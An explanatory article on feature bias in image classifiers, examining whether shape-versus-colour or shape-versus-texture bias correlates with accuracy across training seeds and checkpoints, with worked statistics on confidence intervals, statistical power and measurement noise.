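# Feature bias and classification accuracy across training runs

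## What are feature bias, accuracy and a training run?

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Engineers train it on labelled examples, adjusting its internal weights until its answers fit the labels. They usually judge it by its accuracy, the share of new pictures it labels correctly. Accuracy does not show which properties of a picture the network relies on. Feature bias measures how often a network classifies by one property, such as an object's shape, rather than another, such as its colour, when the two indicate different classes. Two networks can have the same accuracy but different feature biases, and the difference may not show until they are given different kinds of pictures.

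Suppose that networks A and B each label 940 of 1,000 test photographs correctly. A tester then shows them a silver tuning fork, an object neither network was trained on, and tests whether they match it to a black tuning fork or a silver guitar capo (a clamp for the strings). Network A matches it to the black fork by shape, while network B matches it to the capo by colour. This difference didn't show up in the test photographs because shape and colour nearly always led to the same label. The two networks are invented, but the three objects come from a real test by Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017). Their paper, *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, also reports that shape bias varied widely among 15 equally accurate networks.

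### Runs, features and shortcuts

A training run starts from random initial weights and goes through the training pictures in random order. A single number, the seed, determines these random choices. The recipe is everything else that defines the run: the data, the architecture (the layout of the network's layers), the objective that training minimises, the augmentation (random changes to the training pictures, such as cropping or recolouring) and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each weight update). Networks A and B have the same recipe but different seeds. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through a run.

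In-distribution accuracy, or simply accuracy, is the share of held-out examples from the training distribution that a network classifies correctly. A score of 94% on 1,000 photographs is an estimate of the network's true accuracy, which is the share it would classify correctly given unlimited data from that distribution. Shifted accuracy is accuracy on data that differ from the training data in a known or suspected way, such as photographs with added noise or scans from a different instrument.

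A feature, or cue, is a property of the input that carries information about the label. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, reserve "feature" for what a network has learned and "cue" for a property of the object, but many other papers call the property itself a feature. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, formally define a feature as a function of the input that takes exactly as many distinct values as there are classes. Their example is Colored-MNIST, which has two classes of handwritten digits in red or green. The colour feature is 0 for red and 1 for green, and the digit feature is 0 for digits below 5 and 1 for the rest.

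A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions of use. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with this arrangement but no better than chance on pictures without it, so it had learned location instead of shape. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (moons are smaller than stars) would all have passed an ordinary test on pictures with the same arrangement.

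Shortcuts have no agreed formal definition. Li and colleagues list three in use: a feature that fails when the data shift, a feature whose link to the label is not causal, and a feature that small adversarial changes to the input can break. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) defines failure under shift using conditional independence: the shortcut carries information about the label that the core feature lacks during training, but no such information during deployment. On this view, no feature is inherently a shortcut. Colour is a poor way to identify tuning forks, for example, but Ritter and colleagues warn that a shape-biased network may be the wrong starting point for a fruit classifier, since colour often defines a fruit.

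Networks A and B have equivalent accuracy scores, so an engineer can't use those scores to decide which one to keep. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a recipe underspecified when it can return many networks of equivalent in-distribution accuracy. They compare it to a system of linear equations with more unknowns than independent equations, where many solutions fit equally well. Having many solutions becomes a problem when equally accurate networks behave differently on other data, because selecting by accuracy alone then means choosing among them arbitrarily.

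D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between accuracy and good behaviour. They cite a skin-lesion classifier that relied heavily on the ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks may have reflected knowledge that was not in the image. If so, the most accurate network had to use them, and we would expect every seed to show the same defect. Under underspecification, a network that uses the right feature can be just as accurate as one that does not, and the seed may determine which one a run produces. To find out which it produced, an engineer needs a stress test, an evaluation designed to reveal a particular behaviour that in-distribution accuracy does not test. Comparing accuracy across subgroups is one kind of stress test, and measuring shifted accuracy is another. Tests of feature bias use inputs where two features disagree.

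### Two ways to score feature bias

The triple test that Ritter and colleagues used comes from experiments on how children learn words. Each item has a probe image, an image that matches the probe in shape but not in colour, and an image that matches it in colour but not in shape. The tester runs all three through the trained network and records the activations of its last layer before the output. Whichever candidate's activations lie closer to the probe's counts as the answer. The score is

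shape bias = S / N

where S is the number of probes matched to the same-shape item and N is the number of all probes. A score above 0.5 means a preference for shape, and one below 0.5 a preference for colour. Five invented items give the following answers.

| Probe | Same shape | Same colour | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| silver tuning fork | black tuning fork | silver capo | shape | colour |
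| green funnel | white funnel | green brush | shape | colour |
| yellow whisk | grey whisk | yellow sponge | shape | shape |
| blue stapler | red stapler | blue mug | colour | colour |
| orange trowel | black trowel | orange cup | shape | colour |

Network A has a shape bias of 4/5 = 0.8, and network B has a shape bias of 1/5 = 0.2. The method allows only two answers, so every item counts toward the score. The score depends on which items the tester chose. For example, one network in the study by Ritter and colleagues scored 0.68 on 50 laboratory triples and 0.97 on 30 triples of objects found through an image search.

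The cue-conflict test sets shape against texture within a single image. Geirhos and colleagues built the standard version in 2018 with style transfer, an image-processing method that repaints the content of one picture in the surface pattern of another. One of the results is a cat with the skin of an elephant. There are 1,280 such images in 16 everyday categories, and a network may answer with any of the 16. The score is

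shape bias = S / (S + T)

where S counts the answers that name the shape's category and T those that name the texture's. People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network (CNN) trained on the roughly 1.3 million photographs of ImageNet, scored 22.1%. That figure does not contradict the 0.68 from the triple test, because the rival cue there was colour, and a network can prefer shape to colour and texture to shape.

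This second formula does not count answers that match neither cue. Two more invented networks, C and D, show the effect on eight images.

| Shape / texture | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|
| cat / elephant | cat (shape) | cat (shape) |
| car / clock | car (shape) | car (shape) |
| bear / bottle | bear (shape) | bear (shape) |
| boat / chair | boat (shape) | chair (texture) |
| dog / keyboard | dog (shape) | oven (neither) |
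| knife / bird | knife (shape) | truck (neither) |
| oven / elephant | elephant (texture) | dog (neither) |
| truck / clock | clock (texture) | bottle (neither) |

Network C scores 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75 and network D scores 3 / (3 + 1) = 0.75, even though C named the shape on six of the eight images and D on only three. D's score excludes four of its eight answers.

The omission is large in practice. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, report shape match and texture match separately. Their ResNet-50 named the shape on 11.7% of images, the texture on 48.4%, and neither on the remaining 40%, which gives a shape bias of 11.7 / 60.1 = 19.5%. Shape bias can also rise with hardly any gain in the use of shape. When they replaced ordinary supervised training of a ResNet-50 with predicting how far an image had been rotated,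 shape bias rose from 21.9% to 32.3%. Shape match rose only from 13.5% to 14.2%, while texture match fell from 48.2% to 29.8%. A shape-bias figure from this test is therefore hard to interpret without the two match rates.

Researchers still use the formula, but they don't always apply it to the same set of answers. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports the median of the per-category scores, which can differ from the score over all images. Critics, including Kim, Lee and colleagues in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), dispute whether the images separate shape from texture cleanly enough to measure a bias toward either one.

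Neither score shows how much a classifier should rely on a feature. If two features both carry information, the best possible classifier uses both, and there is no particular reason to aim for a score of 0.5. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by using synthetic data for which they could compute the optimal classifier. They measured how closely a network's decisions followed the shortcut rather than the core feature, and subtracted the same quantity for the optimal classifier. Nobody knows the optimal classifier for natural photographs, so the simpler scores remain the usual choice.

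### A feature can be present without being used

Both tests measure a network's behavior, while other studies use probes to examine its activations. A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains to read a property such as shape from the activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. If the probe succeeds on new images, the property is decodable, but the network's decisions may not depend on it.

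In 2019, Hermann and colleagues tested AlexNet, an older convolutional network, on the cue-conflict images. It classified them mostly by texture, but probes on its convolutional layers recovered shape with 77.9% accuracy and texture with only 65.6% (chance was 6.25%). Ranking the two features by decodability would therefore have given the wrong order for the network's preference. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) could decode colour perfectly even from the final convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet with random weights.

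Researchers have to intervene on a model to test whether it uses the information a probe can read. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, to count objects. They copied activations from a run on one image into a run on another and checked whether the model's count changed. In the last layers, probes read the count from the object patches with over 90% accuracy, but swapping those patches' activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the probes were much less accurate, but swapping the activations changed the answer. The experiment shows that the mismatch can run in both directions, but it covers only one small model on artificial images, so it doesn't show how common the mismatch is. In a different setting, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found only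 weak overlap between the internal features that a probe weighted most and those that most affected a model's true-or-false answers.

Feature bias describes which features a model uses. A conflict test measures this bias from the model's answers, but does not identify the mechanism that produced them.

### Seeds, checkpoints and recipes

To test whether accuracy tracks feature bias, researchers measure both in each of several networks and look for a correlation. They can compare finished networks trained with one recipe from different seeds, checkpoints from one run, or networks trained with different recipes. A correlation found in one of these comparisons need not hold in another.

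Time explains much of the difference. Accuracy rises during a run, so a bias that drifts steadily in one direction will correlate with accuracy across checkpoints even if neither affects the other. For example, Li and colleagues saw a network trained on Colored-MNIST learn colour quickly at the start, while the digit became dominant only later. Finished networks from different seeds don't share such a trend, and their accuracies may be so similar that there is little variation for bias to correlate with.

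The relationship between shape bias and accuracy depends on which part of the training recipe varies. Hermann and colleagues found in 2019 that, among 16 architectures, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have higher shape bias. When they kept ResNet-50 and changed mainly the augmentation, shape bias rose from 19.5% to 62.2% while accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

The usual summary is Pearson's correlation coefficient. For networks with accuracies x and biases y, whose averages are x̄ and ȳ, it is

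r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The correlation coefficient runs from −1, when the points lie exactly on a falling line, to +1, when they lie exactly on a rising line. It is 0 when there is no linear relation, so it can be near 0 even when the points follow a curve.

An r computed from a handful of networks is only an estimate, and a 95% confidence interval shows how imprecise it is. If the study were repeated many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true correlation. The standard approximation converts r to z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)], adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3) for n networks, and converts the two ends back. With r = 0.30 and 15 networks, the interval runs from −0.25 to 0.70, a range that includes both weak negative and strong positive correlations. With 150 networks, it runs from 0.15 to 0.44. The calculation assumes that the networks are independent,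 as they are when each is trained from a different seed. Successive checkpoints of one run are not independent, and treating them as if they were usually makes the interval too narrow.

The reliability of a score is the share of its variance across networks that reflects real differences between runs. The rest is measurement noise. Low reliability in either accuracy or bias pulls the expected correlation between them towards zero, so noisy scores can produce a small r even if the two are related.

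## Does accuracy track feature bias across random seeds?

Ritter and colleagues were the first to test this directly. In 2017 they trained 15 networks that differed only in their seeds, then measured each network's bias towards shape over colour and its classification accuracy. They found no detectable correlation between the two, but 15 networks are too few to rule one out. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication with newer networks or more seeds.

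### Fifteen runs of one recipe

All 15 networks were copies of Inception, a convolutional network, trained on ImageNet. The researchers measured shape bias with the triple test. Barrett and Ritter (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks using Cognitive Psychology*, explain that children can guess the meaning of a new word from a single example because they make assumptions that go beyond the evidence, called inductive biases. One of these, shape bias, is the assumption that a noun refers to objects of a certain shape, whatever their colour or texture.

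Inception normally chooses only among the classes it was trained on. To test it with new objects, Ritter and colleagues turned each network into a one-shot classifier, which can learn a new class from a single example. In each triple, the two candidates are the only examples of two new classes, and the classifier assigns the probe to the class of its nearest neighbour. This requires no further training of the network, so the score depends on the features Inception had already learned from ImageNet.

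The researchers used two sets of images. The first came from the Cognitive Development Lab at Indiana University, which lists 10 groups of three objects. Showing each group on 5 backgrounds gave 50 triples. The same 10 comparisons recur on every background, so the 50 triples are not independent tests. The second set had 30 triples of real objects, such as the tuning forks and the guitar capo.

Section 5.1 of the original paper swaps the descriptions of the shape match and the colour match. Section 5.2 gives them correctly, as do Barrett and Ritter.

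### Similar accuracy, different bias

Ritter and colleagues found that the 15 networks had nearly identical classification accuracy by the end of training, but their shape-bias scores varied more.

| | Laboratory triples | Real-object triples |
|---|---|---|
| Number of triples | 50 | 30 |
| Mean shape bias | 0.628 | 0.958 |
| Standard deviation across networks | 0.049 | 0.037 |
| Correlation of bias with accuracy | 0.15 | −0.06 |
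| One-tailed p-value | 0.29 | 0.42 |

On the laboratory set, the average network matched about 31 of the 50 triples by shape, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 triples. On the real-object set, it matched about 29 of 30, with a standard deviation of about one triple. Scores on the real-object set were so close to the maximum that they had little room to vary, which makes any relation with accuracy harder to see.

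Fifteen networks are enough to estimate the average bias fairly well. The standard error of the laboratory mean is 0.049/√15 = 0.013, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.60 to 0.66 for the average that this recipe would produce on these triples. A single network gives a less reliable estimate. For example, the Inception network that scored 0.68 on the same triples was about one standard deviation above the mean of the 15. Barrett and Ritter concluded that researchers need a large sample of trained models, just as psychologists don't draw conclusions from one subject.

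The p-values come from a standard test of whether a correlation differs from zero. For the laboratory triples, the test statistic is

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²) = 0.15 × √13 / √(1 − 0.0225) ≈ 0.55

If accuracy and bias were unrelated, a study of 15 networks would find a correlation of 0.15 or higher about 29% of the time, so the result is consistent with no correlation. The correlation of −0.06 on the real-object triples (t about −0.22) is also consistent with no correlation.

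These correlations use ordinary classification accuracy. In describing the finding, Barrett and Ritter write that networks with very different shape biases achieve the same one-shot learning performance. That may be true, but the correlations are not direct evidence for it, because a network could be good at sorting photographs into familiar classes and worse at learning a new class from one example.

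### How precise is a correlation from 15 runs?

A high p-value does not show that the true correlation is zero. To see which values remain plausible, we can calculate a confidence interval with the same conversion from r to z as before, known as Fisher's z. For r = 0.15 and n = 15, the steps are:

- z = ½ ln(1.15/0.85) = 0.151
- standard error = 1/√(15 − 3) = 0.289
- margin = 1.96 × 0.289 = 0.566
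- interval for z = −0.415 to 0.717

Converting the two ends back with r = (e²ᶻ − 1)/(e²ᶻ + 1) gives a 95% interval of −0.392 to 0.615 for the correlation. The same calculation for the real-object triples gives about −0.56 to 0.47. At the upper end of the laboratory interval, accuracy and bias would share 0.615² = 38% of their variance. At the lower end, they would share 15%, and more accurate networks would rely less on shape. The interval includes zero, so the data are also compatible with no correlation.

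The estimated correlation of 0.15 lies halfway between 0 and 0.30, so it fits a moderate positive correlation about as well as it fits none. If the true correlation were 0.30, about 29% of studies with 15 networks would still give an estimate of 0.15 or lower.

The correlations for the two sets of triples use the same 15 networks and accuracy scores, not 30 separate networks, so a chance pattern in those scores affects both results.

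How many runs would settle the matter? The answer depends on the size of the correlation that researchers want to be able to detect. The usual target is 80% power, meaning that if the true correlation has the stated size, the study has an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of runs is

n = [(1.96 + 0.842)/z]² + 3

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the power. For a true correlation of 0.15, z is 0.151 and

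n = (2.802/0.1511)² + 3 ≈ 347

Stronger correlations need far fewer runs:

| True correlation | Approximate number of runs for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 347 |
| 0.30 | 85 |
| 0.50 | 29 |
| 0.67 | 15 |

With 15 runs, the experiment had a good chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.67 or higher. Its chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.15 was about 8%, barely above the test's 5% false-positive rate. Ritter and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which checks for a correlation in only one direction and needs fewer runs, but it would still take about 274 runs to detect a correlation of 0.15.

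These calculations use measured scores, and noise in those scores pulls their correlation towards zero. The noise may be large, since *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) attributes most of the difference in accuracy between seeds to the limited size of the test set.

The experiment better supports a different claim, that networks with nearly the same accuracy can have different shape biases. Two networks would be enough to show this, without a precise estimate of the correlation, if the gap between their bias scores were larger than the noise from testing them on a few dozen triples. This claim can hold even if accuracy and bias are correlated. If the true correlation were 0.5, accuracy would explain 25% of the variance in bias, and equally accurate networks could still differ a good deal.

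### Bias changes during training

Ritter and colleagues also measured shape bias at successive checkpoints. It appeared early in training, long before the networks stopped improving much. Barrett and Ritter compare this to human development, in which shape bias strengthens through childhood and is strongest in adults.

The bias then kept fluctuating within each run, even when classification performance was nearly the same from one checkpoint to the next. A network's final bias score therefore depends partly on when training happened to stop. Suppose two networks' biases both move between 0.58 and 0.68 late in training. If training stops when one is at 0.58 and the other is at 0.68, the networks will appear to have different biases, although the seeds have not produced any lasting difference. Averaging the bias over several late checkpoints from each run would help separate lasting differences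 from these fluctuations.

More recent work has found closer links between bias and error within a run. *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias* (2025) examined networks whose test error fell, rose and fell again during training, a pattern known as double descent. Shape and texture bias, measured from the networks' convolutional layers, tended to change in step with the error. The paper calculated this correlation over training for different architectures and proportions of wrong labels in the training data. This is consistent with the result from the 15 Inception networks, which concerns finished networks rather than checkpoints.

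### A network can inherit bias from another network

The 2017 experiment included a second kind of model, the Matching Network, which DeepMind researchers had designed for one-shot learning. It compares a new image with a handful of labelled examples, using a learned attention mechanism to weight each example. In this experiment, an Inception network supplied its input features.

Ritter and colleagues found that each Matching Network inherited the shape bias of the Inception network that provided its inputs, and that training for a new task did not replace this bias. The seed of the first training run can therefore affect the behaviour of a system built later, even one with a different architecture and objective.

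Inherited features also limit how much evidence the Matching Networks can add about accuracy. If ten Matching Networks take their features from one Inception network, their biases are likely to be similar, so treating them as ten independent runs would make a correlation look more precise than it is. A larger study would have to train a new feature network for each seed.

### Later evidence

The closest follow-ups each repeat part of the experiment. In *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, Feinman and Lake (2018) studied how much data a network needs to acquire a shape bias. They used much smaller networks and artificial objects, and found that a simple network could learn the bias from as few as three examples of each of four categories. As the bias developed, the networks learned words faster. This links shape bias to performance during learning, but does not show whether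 the more accurate of two trained networks will have the stronger bias.

*A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) used the triple format again, with texture instead of colour as the rival cue, to test a wide range of pre-trained networks. When the researchers removed the background texture from the standard cue-conflict images, all the networks preferred shape. The position of the objects also mattered. A ResNet-50 with random weights stayed close to chance on new stimuli placed at random positions in the image. The study shows that the results of a triple test depend heavily on how its images are constructed, but comparing different pre-trained networks cannot isolate the effect of the seed.

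The best later evidence on repeated runs comes from Kalischek, Caye Daudt and colleagues (2022), in *BiasBed*. They trained a standard ResNet-50 ten times on ImageNet and tested it after every epoch (one pass through the training data). Their test sets included cue-conflict images, as well as silhouettes and edge drawings, which keep an object's shape but remove most of its texture. The table gives the mean accuracy and standard deviation across the ten runs, using the checkpoint with the best ImageNet validation score from each run. The last column gives the mean when the researchers instead picked the best epoch for each test set with hindsight.

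| Test images | Accuracy at selected checkpoint (%) | Accuracy at best epoch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 73.8 ± 0.2 | – |
| Silhouettes | 47.3 ± 2.4 | 50.8 |
| Edge drawings | 22.6 ± 3.3 | 32.6 |
| Cue-conflict images | 22.2 ± 0.9 | 26.4 |

Runs that were almost indistinguishable on ImageNet differed much more on the other images. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was about 16 times as large for edge drawings as for ImageNet photographs, although the smaller specialised test sets may explain part of the gap. Accuracy also changed substantially within runs. Checkpoints chosen by ImageNet score were 10 percentage points less accurate on edge drawings than the best epoch. The best-epoch figures are somewhat inflated because picking the highest of many noisy scores favours lucky ones, and Kalischek and colleagues advise against selecting models this way.

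These results agree with the 2017 finding that networks with similar accuracy can respond differently to shape, and that those responses fluctuate during training. They do not test the correlation it reported, because the scores are accuracies on unusual images, and a network can do badly on edge drawings without favouring texture or colour when these conflict with shape. The main analysis also compares training methods and does not report whether, among the ten runs, those with higher ImageNet accuracy did better or worse on the shape tests. Ten runs would give an even wider interval than 15.

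Studies with more networks have usually varied more than the random seed. *Connecting metrics for shape-texture knowledge in computer vision* (2023), for example, calculated the correlation between shape bias and accuracy for each of 16 families of related models. The correlation was 0.78 among ResNeXt models, a family of convolutional networks, and 0.22 among vision transformers, where it was not statistically significant. Models within a family can differ in size or training as well as in seed, so neither number can replace the missing correlation across seeds.

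A proper replication would need hundreds of runs of one recipe, which takes a lot of compute with ImageNet but is feasible with small networks. It would also need more test items than the original 80 triples, and several late checkpoints from each run. Larger test sets now exist, such as the 6,000 images (300 in each of 20 classes) that Kim and colleagues released in 2026, although that set tests shape and texture instead of shape and colour. Results from small networks might not apply to Inception or current models, but they could at least distinguish a correlation near zero from a moderate one.

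## How much of the difference between runs is measurement noise?

Nearly all of the difference in accuracy between runs is noise, at least for a standard image classifier trained to completion and tested on the same kind of pictures it was trained on. Keller Jordan showed this in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023, revised 2024) by repeating the same training tens of thousands of times. The bias scores from 2017 come from far smaller tests, and we can't tell from the published figures how much of their variation was real. Noise in either score makes a correlation between them harder to find.

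### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

Jordan trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in 10 classes with 10,000 test images. Jordan did 60,000 runs at each of four training lengths, and runs of the same length differed only in their seeds.

| Training length | Standard deviation of test accuracy (points) | Gap between best and worst run (points) |
|---|---|---|
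| 0 epochs (untrained) | 1.87 | 13.2 |
| 4 epochs | 0.56 | 6.6 |
| 16 epochs | 0.19 | 1.7 |
| 64 epochs | 0.15 | 1.4 |

After 64 epochs the average network scored 94.42%, but the highest-scoring one exceeded 95%. An engineer might therefore train many networks and keep the best one. To find out whether this would help, Jordan divided the test images into two halves of 5,000 and scored every network on both. If a high score on the first half reflects a better network, that network should also score well on the second.

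With short training, networks that scored higher on the first half of the test images also tended to score higher on the second half. With 64 epochs, this correlation almost disappeared, and the network with the best score on the first half was no better than average on the second. The top quarter of networks on the first half beat the average on the second by only 0.02 percentage points. If the scores roughly follow a normal distribution, those networks had led by about a quarter of a percentage point on the first half, so they lost more than nine-tenths of their lead on the second.

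### Independent errors

Jordan's explanation is that a fully trained network's errors behave like independent coin flips. Each image has its own error rate, which is the share of runs that misclassify it. This rate may be close to zero for a clear photograph and above one half for a confusing one. Errors are independent if knowing that a run misclassified one image doesn't help predict whether it misclassified another.

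Of the networks trained for 64 epochs, 36.2% classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the errors are independent, 0.362 × 0.607 = 21.97% of networks should get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%. Among nearly 50 million pairs of test images, the actual figure differed from the prediction by more than two percentage points for only five pairs.

With independent errors, the variance of the test-set error across runs is

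variance = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

where n is the number of test images and εᵢ is the error rate of image i. For 64 epochs, this formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. For 4 epochs, it predicts 0.22 points, far below the observed 0.56. The excess suggests real differences in quality, because a worse network makes extra errors across the whole test set, so its errors tend to occur together.

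Jordan proved that this excess, slightly rescaled, gives an unbiased estimate of the variance in true accuracy:

variance in true accuracy = n/(n − 1) × [observed variance − (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)]

An invented example with two images and four runs shows how the formula works. For simplicity, these four are the only runs the recipe can produce.

| Run | Recipe P, images 1 and 2 | Recipe Q, images 1 and 2 |
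|---|---|---|
| 1 | right, right | right, right |
| 2 | right, wrong | right, right |
| 3 | wrong, right | wrong, wrong |
| 4 | wrong, wrong | wrong, wrong |

In both recipes, half the runs get each image wrong, so independent errors would give a variance of (0.25 + 0.25)/4 = 0.125. Recipe P's four error rates are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Their variance is also 0.125, so the estimated variance in true accuracy is zero, and the networks differ only in which images they miss. Recipe Q's error rates are 0, 0, 1 and 1, with a variance of 0.25. The estimate is 2 × (0.25 − 0.125) = 0.25, so recipe Q produces some good networks and some bad ones.

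For the 64-epoch networks, the formula gives a standard deviation in true accuracy of 0.033 points. If true accuracy is roughly normally distributed, about 95% of runs are within 0.07 points of its average.

Networks this close in quality still disagree on some images. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 at the start of a 128-epoch run and compared the result with an unaltered run from the same seed. The two networks disagreed on 5.14% of test images on average, almost as many as networks trained from different seeds (5.19%). A tiny change early in training is therefore enough to change which images a network gets wrong, with almost no effect on its error rate over a much larger set of images.

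### Why test scores vary when quality does not

Jordan traced the remaining variation to a property called class-wise calibration, which other researchers had described in 2021. Suppose we collect all the images that 30% to 40% of runs label "cat". If the recipe is calibrated, 30% to 40% of those images really are cats.

With two classes, this property leads to a simple formula. Take the images that a share q of runs assign to the first class. Calibration means that a share q of them belong to that class. A run is wrong when it says "first" and the truth is "second", or the reverse, so the error rate is q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q). The variance of a single error across runs is q(1 − q), which is half the error rate. Averaging over n test images, and ignoring the small variance in true accuracy, gives

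test-set variance ≈ error rate / 2n

The accuracy of a two-class recipe with a 5% error rate and 10,000 test images should therefore have a standard deviation across runs of √(0.05/20,000), or about 0.16 points, even if every run is equally good. Jordan tested the formula on 511 two-class tasks, made by dividing the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it predicted the observed standard deviations with an R² of 0.996. With k classes and n test images, calibration gives only a lower bound on the variance, error rate/(nk). For the 64-epoch networks, this bound corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.07 points, half the observed value.

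The usual error bar for an accuracy score is larger. It assumes all images are equally difficult and gives √(0.944 × 0.056/10,000) = 0.23 points for these networks. This overstates the variance between seeds by a factor of about 2.5, because most test images are easy and nearly every run gets them right.

The usual error bar includes uncertainty from the choice of test images, which comparing seeds on the same images leaves out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls this data noise and separates it from prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question. In Jordan's experiment, subtracting the independent-error variance from the variance behind the usual error bar leaves data noise with a standard deviation of about 0.18 points. Even the average over 60,000 runs is uncertain by roughly that much as an estimate of the recipe's true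 accuracy. Data noise matters less when comparing seeds, because an unusually easy test set raises every network's score.

### Where runs really do differ

The same estimator also shows that some recipes produce runs that differ in quality. The table shows Jordan's standard deviations and the reliability, calculated by dividing the true standard deviation by the measured one and squaring the result.

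| Networks and test | Measured SD (points) | True SD (points) | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| ResNet-18 on ImageNet | 0.118 | 0.034 | 0.08 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 2.24 | 2.08 | 0.86 |

Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large, the two sizes of a 2018 language model, 1,000 times each on MRPC, the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. BERT-large was unstable. Its test accuracy varied by more than 15 points between runs, and most of that variation was real rather than measurement noise. Training BERT-large several times and keeping the best run is therefore a sensible strategy. For BERT-base, the same strategy would mostly select lucky runs, since the 15% of runs that scored highest on the validation set beat the average on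 the test set by only 0.09 points.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also affected how much runs differed. In 64-epoch CIFAR-10 training, a rate of 0.5 gave the highest average accuracy and the lowest variance. Doubling the rate raised the estimated variance in true accuracy about fivefold, but engineers who look only at test scores could easily miss this because the measured standard deviation rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points.

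Real differences between runs also appear on test data that differ from the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on ImageNet and tested them on four other test sets. ImageNet-V2 is a new collection meant to match the original. The other three contain different kinds of images, such as everyday objects in unusual positions, artistic renditions and sketches.

| Test set | SD of true accuracy (points) |
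|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet (unusual positions and settings) | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

The networks' true accuracies varied more than seven times as much on sketches as on ordinary ImageNet photographs. A group of 50 such networks would, on average, contain a pair whose accuracies on sketches differ by more than a percentage point. Jordan did not find out why accuracy varied more on sketches. One possible reason is that the networks rely on shape to different degrees, although accuracy on sketches does not measure that reliance directly.

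*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found another exception, this time in language models. It repeated a fine-tuning run with different seeds but the same training data, hyperparameters and benchmark. The variation between seeds was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote. Independent errors cannot produce more variation than the sampling error, so much of the difference between those runs was probably real. Jordan's results for standard image classifiers therefore don't automatically apply to other training recipes.

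### What noise does to a correlation

Suppose that each network has a true accuracy X and a true bias Y, and that we measure x = X + e and y = Y + f, where e and f are noise. If the noise is unrelated to the true values and e is unrelated to f, the covariance of x and y equals the covariance of X and Y. The variances do grow. By the definition of reliability, the variance of x is the variance of X divided by the reliability of x, and the same holds for y. Putting these into the formula for a correlation gives

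observed r = true r × √(reliability of accuracy × reliability of bias)

This is the correlation we would expect to observe with many runs. The result goes back to Charles Spearman in 1904, and psychologists still run into the problem. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, point out that a task can produce the same effect in nearly every person and still rank people poorly because they differ so little. With the same measurement error, a more uniform group always gives a lower reliability. Similarly, a stable training recipe gives engineers consistent results, but its networks are so similar in quality that test accuracy is nearly useless for ranking them.

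For the 64-epoch CIFAR-10 networks, the reliability of accuracy is (0.033/0.149)² ≈ 0.05. Even if true accuracy were perfectly correlated with bias, and bias were measured without any noise, the expected correlation would be only √0.05 ≈ 0.22. A study would need about 160 runs for an 80% chance of detecting it. Weaker relations and noisier bias scores need many more:

| True correlation | Reliability of bias | Expected observed correlation | Runs for 80% power |
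|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.22 | 160 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 320 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 640 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 1,280 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 3,550 |

The reliability of 0.05 is uncertain. The lead of 0.02 points in the split-half test suggests a higher figure, about 0.14 for the full test set. A perfect relation would then appear as a correlation of about 0.37, and detecting it would take roughly 55 runs, still far more than 15.

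The noise variance is inversely proportional to the number of test images, so raising the reliability of accuracy from 0.05 to 0.5 would take about 190,000 images instead of 10,000. The networks' true accuracies would still have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. A strong correlation between bias and accuracy might interest a researcher, but differences this small would hardly matter to an engineer choosing a network.

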